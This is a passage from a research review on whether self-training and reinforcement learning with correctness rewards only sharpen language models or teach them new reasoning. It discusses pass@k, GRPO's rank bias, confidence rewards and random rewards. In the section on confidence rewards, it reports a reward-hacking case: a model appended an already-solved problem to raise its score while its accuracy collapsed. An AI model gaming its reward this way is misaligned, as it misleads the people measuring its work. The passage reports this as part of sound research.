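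Some of the gain carried over to harder puzzles. On puzzles with six to eight people, which were absent from the training data, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 10.3% to 17.5% after one round of self-training and to 19.7% after three. One round with true answers gave 21.4%. Over all puzzles, the first round of self-training added 9.7 points, the second 2.6 and the third 0.8. When a round with true answers followed the first round of self-training, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 53.2%, so training on the model's own verdicts had left considerable room for improvement.

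The researchers interpret these gains as sharpening because pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1% over the three rounds while pass@32 hardly changed (78.0% to 78.8%). The puzzles are a poor test of this because a puzzle with n people has only 2^n possible answers, so 32 random guesses would solve about 60% of the test set. Pass@32 can therefore stay high whether or not the model reasons better. The researchers found the same pattern on competition mathematics, where guessing is much harder, but the base model's pass@32 was already 93.8%, which left little room to improve.

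*Phantom Gains* (2026) tests more directly whether self-training reaches new problems. It compares fine-tuning on the model's own filtered solutions with fine-tuning on an external teacher's, using the same stream of questions and the same amount of data. In each of three runs, self-training reached zero to two of the problems that the base model seldom solved, while training on the teacher's solutions reached eight to eleven. A uniform proportional improvement on every problem could explain the self-training results. Of the ten problems that the base model never solved, self-training reached two and training on the teacher's solutions reached five, a difference that could be due to chance.

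## Whether reinforcement learning with correctness rewards only sharpens

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several responses to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training raises the probability of the right ones. The marks are outside information, which a closed self-training loop lacks, so the data-processing inequality does not apply. Even so, many researchers argue that RLVR mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce. They often call this sharpening, but Huang and colleagues use the term more strictly, requiring probability to move toward responses with a higher self-reward. A correct solution can have a low self-reward, so RLVR can meet the looser definition without meeting the strict one.

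### The pass@k test

If RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent, a patient user should find the same solutions by drawing more often from the base model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k. For each problem they drew n responses, counted the correct ones, c, and estimated the chance that a random k of the n include a correct one:

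pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 3 of 256 responses are correct, pass@16 is about 18%.

They mostly used models that other groups had already trained with GRPO, the algorithm in Karan and Du's comparison. For mathematics these were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and they also tested models for programming and for questions about images. The trained models led with one draw per problem (k = 1), and the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of draws. On the quantitative reasoning problems in Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On about fifty consecutive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the base model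 solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives percentages on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
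| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Pass@1 nearly tripled on Omni-MATH, while pass@256 fell by about five points, or 43 problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that base models consistently surpass trained ones at large k, but some of their results do not fit this. Of the six training algorithms they compared, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model at pass@256 on Omni-MATH (69.2% to 69.7%). All six exceeded it on MATH500, where the base score of 96.2% leaves little room for improvement. The safer reading is that RLVR did not clearly improve performance at large k and that longer training reduced it.

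Lower diversity explains part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, and its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model at every k tested.

### What the curves can and cannot establish

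Guessing can inflate pass@k when answers are short. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with an average accuracy below 5%. On grade-school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, the base model had sound solutions to five of six and the trained model to four of six. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing produced the whole pattern.

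Crossing curves also do not prove that a model has learned nothing. Suppose a base model solves half of its problems with probability 0.1 per draw and the other half with probability 0.01, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.002. Pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, and pass@256 falls from 96% to 70%. The fall shows that training made some rare solutions rarer, but it does not explain how the model became so reliable on the first half.

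A rise in pass@k at large k does not prove that a model has learned something new, since Talwar and colleagues found that mild sharpening, with no outside reward, can raise pass@k.

The comparison also gives the base model a verifier. In the table, Qwen2.5-7B scores 69.1% on Omni-MATH with 256 draws only because a program picks out the correct answer if there is one. Without that program, a user would have 256 candidates, about 26 of them correct on an average problem, and no certain way to tell which. The trained model scores 28.3% without needing the program at the time of use. The base model's high pass@k therefore shows that sampling can produce correct solutions, but not that the model's own likelihood could select them.

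### Same support, new weights

A distribution's support is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once under unlimited sampling. Training expands capability if it adds a problem to this set, and improves efficiency if it makes one already in it easier to solve.

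The definition is clear, but a language model can hardly ever meet the condition for expansion. Softmax, the formula that turns raw scores into token probabilities, never gives exactly zero. Without truncation, every model can therefore produce every finite response, and every problem with a written solution lies within every model's boundary. Truncation does create zeros, and Yue and colleagues sampled with top-p 0.95, which makes some responses impossible. They concede that an astronomically large k would find any solution, and they base their argument on k of 128 to 1,024, where the base models already succeed.

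Some solutions are rare in the base model's samples, while others are so improbable that no practical number of draws would find them. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on five decisions, each of which the base model makes one time in 20, and the rest of the text follows easily. The base model makes all five about three times in ten million draws. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the model makes all five in 59% of draws. Training would then have made a practically unreachable solution common without changing the support.

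One of Yue and colleagues' tests could not detect such a change. They had Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version answer two AIME problems 16 times each, and measured how predictable each response was to the base model, averaged over tokens. The trained model's responses were about as predictable as the base model's more typical ones. The five decisions in the example add only 15 to the total negative log-probability, or 0.015 per token, so they would hardly change the average. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) intervenes on a base model as it works on hard competition problems, and attributes the gain from training to just such a small number of decisions that the base model would not make.

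On easier problems, the base model can usually already produce a correct solution. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterward. The base model solved 23.5% of them in a single random draw, 78% within eight draws and all 29 within 64. For these problems, RLVR raised the frequency of correct solutions that the base model could already produce.

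### GRPO's rank bias

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, offer a mechanism for the loss at large k. They studied proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only valid proofs, which rules out lucky guesses. Their algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to one problem, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0.
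2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
3. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the others. Once a response's probability has changed by a factor of 1 + ε or 1 − ε, a limit called the clip, the response stops contributing. An optional penalty on the KL divergence keeps the model near a reference.

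When every response in a group is right, or every one is wrong, all advantages are zero and the problem teaches the model nothing.

He et al. first ask which solutions must become more likely for pass@N to rise. If training multiplies the probability p of solving a problem by 1.2, the expected pass@N goes from 1 − (1 − p)^N to 1 − (1 − 1.2p)^N. For p = 1/2, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60% and pass@512 stays at 100%. For p = 1/512, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70% and pass@1 barely changes. Gains at a given N therefore come mostly from solutions whose probability is near 1/N.

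He and colleagues then used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model for Lean proofs, on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts each. Training raised pass@N for N from 1 to 16, but the base model did better at the largest N. To see why, they ranked the 32 attempts at each of the first 800 problems by their probability under the original model, and checked which correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. The correct proofs that ranked highest usually became more likely, while the lowest-ranked almost never did. They call this rank bias.

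The objective does not favor common proofs over rare ones. Raising a rare proof's probability by 20% earns as much as doing the same for a common one, and takes less probability away from other responses. With a KL penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. He and colleagues therefore suspect that the preference for common proofs comes from the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Common proofs may share many steps, so that an update that makes one more likely also makes the others more likely.

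Their main remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays more for rare proofs:

r_i = R(x, y_i) · (1 − 0.25 · (G − rank(y_i)) / G).

R is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, G is the group size, and the most likely response has rank 0. If only the most and least likely responses in a group of four are correct, they get rewards of 0.75 and 0.94, respectively. Their advantages are 0.77 and 1.21, whereas both would be 1 if the reward were R alone. Invalid proofs still get a reward of 0, and the algorithm still skips groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

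Taking several optimization steps per batch has a similar effect, because common proofs reach the clipping limit after the first step and later steps can act only on the rare ones. It also slows training, which became unstable with four steps. He and colleagues also raised the KL penalty, which on its own stopped the decline at large N but brought no substantial gain.

Over one pass through the training theorems, the unchanged model proved 7,707 of 9,600, standard GRPO 7,860, and GRPO with the unlikeliness reward and two steps per batch 8,065. He et al. then used the last version in a larger run on 11,000 theorems. The table compares the percentage of theorems proved after this run with the percentages for the starting model and for DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning on the same model.

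| Model | Held-out theorems, pass@32 | Held-out theorems, pass@128 | miniF2F test, pass@32 | miniF2F test, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3 | 83.1 | 47.1 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 84.8 | 87.5 | 49.2 | 51.2 |
| He and colleagues | 84.3 | 88.8 | 48.8 | 50.6 |

Their model beats the starting model by 5.7 points at 128 draws on the held-out theorems, which is strong evidence that RLVR can raise pass@k at fairly large k. But DeepSeek's model, also trained with GRPO, improved nearly as much without the unlikeliness reward. DeepSeek has not released its training data, so some of the held-out theorems may have been in it. If none were, a larger run can overcome rank bias. The theorems also suit the method, because an earlier, very compute-intensive search had already found proofs for them. Nearly all of the proofs were shorter than 512 tokens, and He and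 colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to long reasoning.

Whether training only sharpens may also depend on how it treats wrong responses. *CoRPO* (2025) cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which training only with penalties for wrong responses improved pass@k at every k, while training only with rewards for correct ones reduced diversity.

### Confidence as the only reward

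If RLVR mainly brings out what the base model already has, a reward without correctness information might do the same. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO with the model's confidence as the reward instead of the verifier's scores. They measured confidence by self-certainty, the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of a response. Self-certainty is zero if the model gives every token the same probability, and large if it gives most tokens almost none. The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics with greedy decoding.

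| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

On these tests, training on the verifier's correctness rewards helped little more than training on the model's own confidence. The two rewards still seem to change the model in different ways. Qwen2.5-3B reached 67.2% after one round of training on confidence followed by one on correctness, compared with 64.4% after two rounds on correctness.

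The confidence scores came from the model being trained, not from the frozen base model that the definition of a self-reward requires. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen scorer, the model learned after about 100 steps to append an extra problem that it had already solved, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. When they rewarded the log-probability of the whole response, as in maximum-likelihood sharpening, Qwen2.5-3B's responses quickly became very short and its accuracy fell. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, dividing the log-probability by length made the responses too long instead. The rewards closest to the sharpening theory were the ones that failed, at least under this training recipe.

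The method needs a base model that can already handle the subject and the format. Llama3.2-3B without instruction tuning stayed near zero on competition mathematics. Part of the gain elsewhere may also come from learning the format. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on grade-school problems, but it initially answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed even the confidence signal. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

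| A response earns the reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the most common of 64 answers by the base model | 27.1 |
| It matches a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts an answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A coin flip contains no information about the response, so the improvement has to come from the model and the training procedure. Shao and colleagues examined this model's tendency to reason by writing Python code without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers included such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, the share of answers with code was around 90% or higher. This shift explains only part of the gain. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, moving every answer to code would have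 raised overall accuracy to 60.9%, but the model reached 70.8% with random rewards.

The gain may largely be sharpening. In Karan and Du's experiments, lowering the temperature alone gave the same model almost as large a gain, although prompts and sampling settings may differ between the two papers. Shao and colleagues note that the model is very sensitive to its prompt and that even an irrelevant prompt can sometimes give it a high starting score.

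Without clipping, random rewards would raise each response's probability as often as they lowered it, and the average effect would be zero. Clipping cuts off some of these changes, so they no longer cancel exactly. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that this bias amplifies the model's tendencies from before training. By contrast, He and colleagues attribute a similar effect, rank bias, to the optimizer and not the loss. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's outputs.

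Leaked test questions are a rival explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable RLVR results to contaminated data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards make Qwen models retrieve memorized answers. The second paper treats every question that flips from wrong to right as leaked, which is a strong assumption because lowering the temperature also flips many questions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that none of its training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This suggests that its training data was new to the model, but does not show that the test questions were. The most direct evidence comes from AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in Shao and colleagues' study. On that test, the correct reward clearly outperformed the others, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

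The results also depend heavily on the model family. Spurious rewards almost always failed on Llama and OLMo models and sometimes lowered their scores. OLMo2 improved significantly only with true answers. Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards badly damaged even Qwen2.5-3B. Experiments on Qwen2.5-Math alone are therefore weak evidence about what RLVR does in general.

### What an outside verifier adds

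A verifier's correctness reward can raise the probability of responses that likelihood-based sharpening would suppress. In the toy model, maximum-likelihood sharpening lowers the probability of A2 even if A2 is the only correct response. Suppose instead that training maximizes the average correctness reward minus 0.2 times the KL divergence from the base model. The ideal model then multiplies each response's base probability by exp(reward/0.2) and renormalizes. This multiplies A2's odds against each wrong response by e⁵, or about 148, and raises A2's probability from 0.06 to 0.90. Both procedures reweight responses within the same support, but they move A2's probability in opposite directions because the verifier alone determines which responses the second procedure favours.

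How much a verifier helps in practice depends on how wrong the model's own preferences are. The OLMo2, AIME 2025 and Lean proof results all show gains over either the model's own signals or the unchanged model.

A verifier gives no training signal on problems the model never solves. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites an argument by Davis and Recht that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answers. For language models, the limit is gradual. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 32 attempts contains a success, and so gives a training signal, about 3% of the time. Poor coverage therefore slows learning from a verifier much as it slows best-of-N.

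But the argument treats each problem separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Learning from problems it can sometimes solve can make it more likely to solve others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) builds on this idea. It observes that standard RLVR has nothing to reinforce on problems at the edge of a model's ability, which most need new reasoning, and claims that a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

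### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

The main counterclaim to Yue and colleagues comes from NVIDIA's work on Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which trains for far more steps. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL expanded what models could solve, but after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance stagnated or declined. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, samples more responses per problem instead. Yue and colleagues tried a smaller increase, from 8 responses to 32, which raised pass@k slightly but left the trained model behind the base model at large k. They trained for at most a few hundred steps and leave open whether more training could reverse the result.

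*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports a benefit from longer training. Early gains came mostly from the model putting its answers in the required format. After an apparent plateau, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient marking, which the paper interprets as a modest gain in reasoning.

The choice of task may explain much of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled the data used at each stage of training. RLVR raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the problems used for RLVR were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Most pass@k studies test mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so a base model can already solve nearly all of the problems if sampled enough times.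 Studies of artificial tasks more often report new abilities. If task choice explains the disagreement, both sets of results are correct for the tasks they tested.

Even on an artificial task, what looks like a new ability can be an existing skill extended to harder problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned to solve modular arithmetic puzzles by reasoning forward, reasoning backward, or choosing between the two at random, and then trained with RLVR. RLVR extended the single-strategy models' skills from problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine. Their accuracy then levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning, and it hardly improved on the kind of problem their strategy did not suit. The model that knew both strategies learned which kind of problem each one suited and became much better at backward reasoning where it was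 useful, but it did not invent a third strategy.
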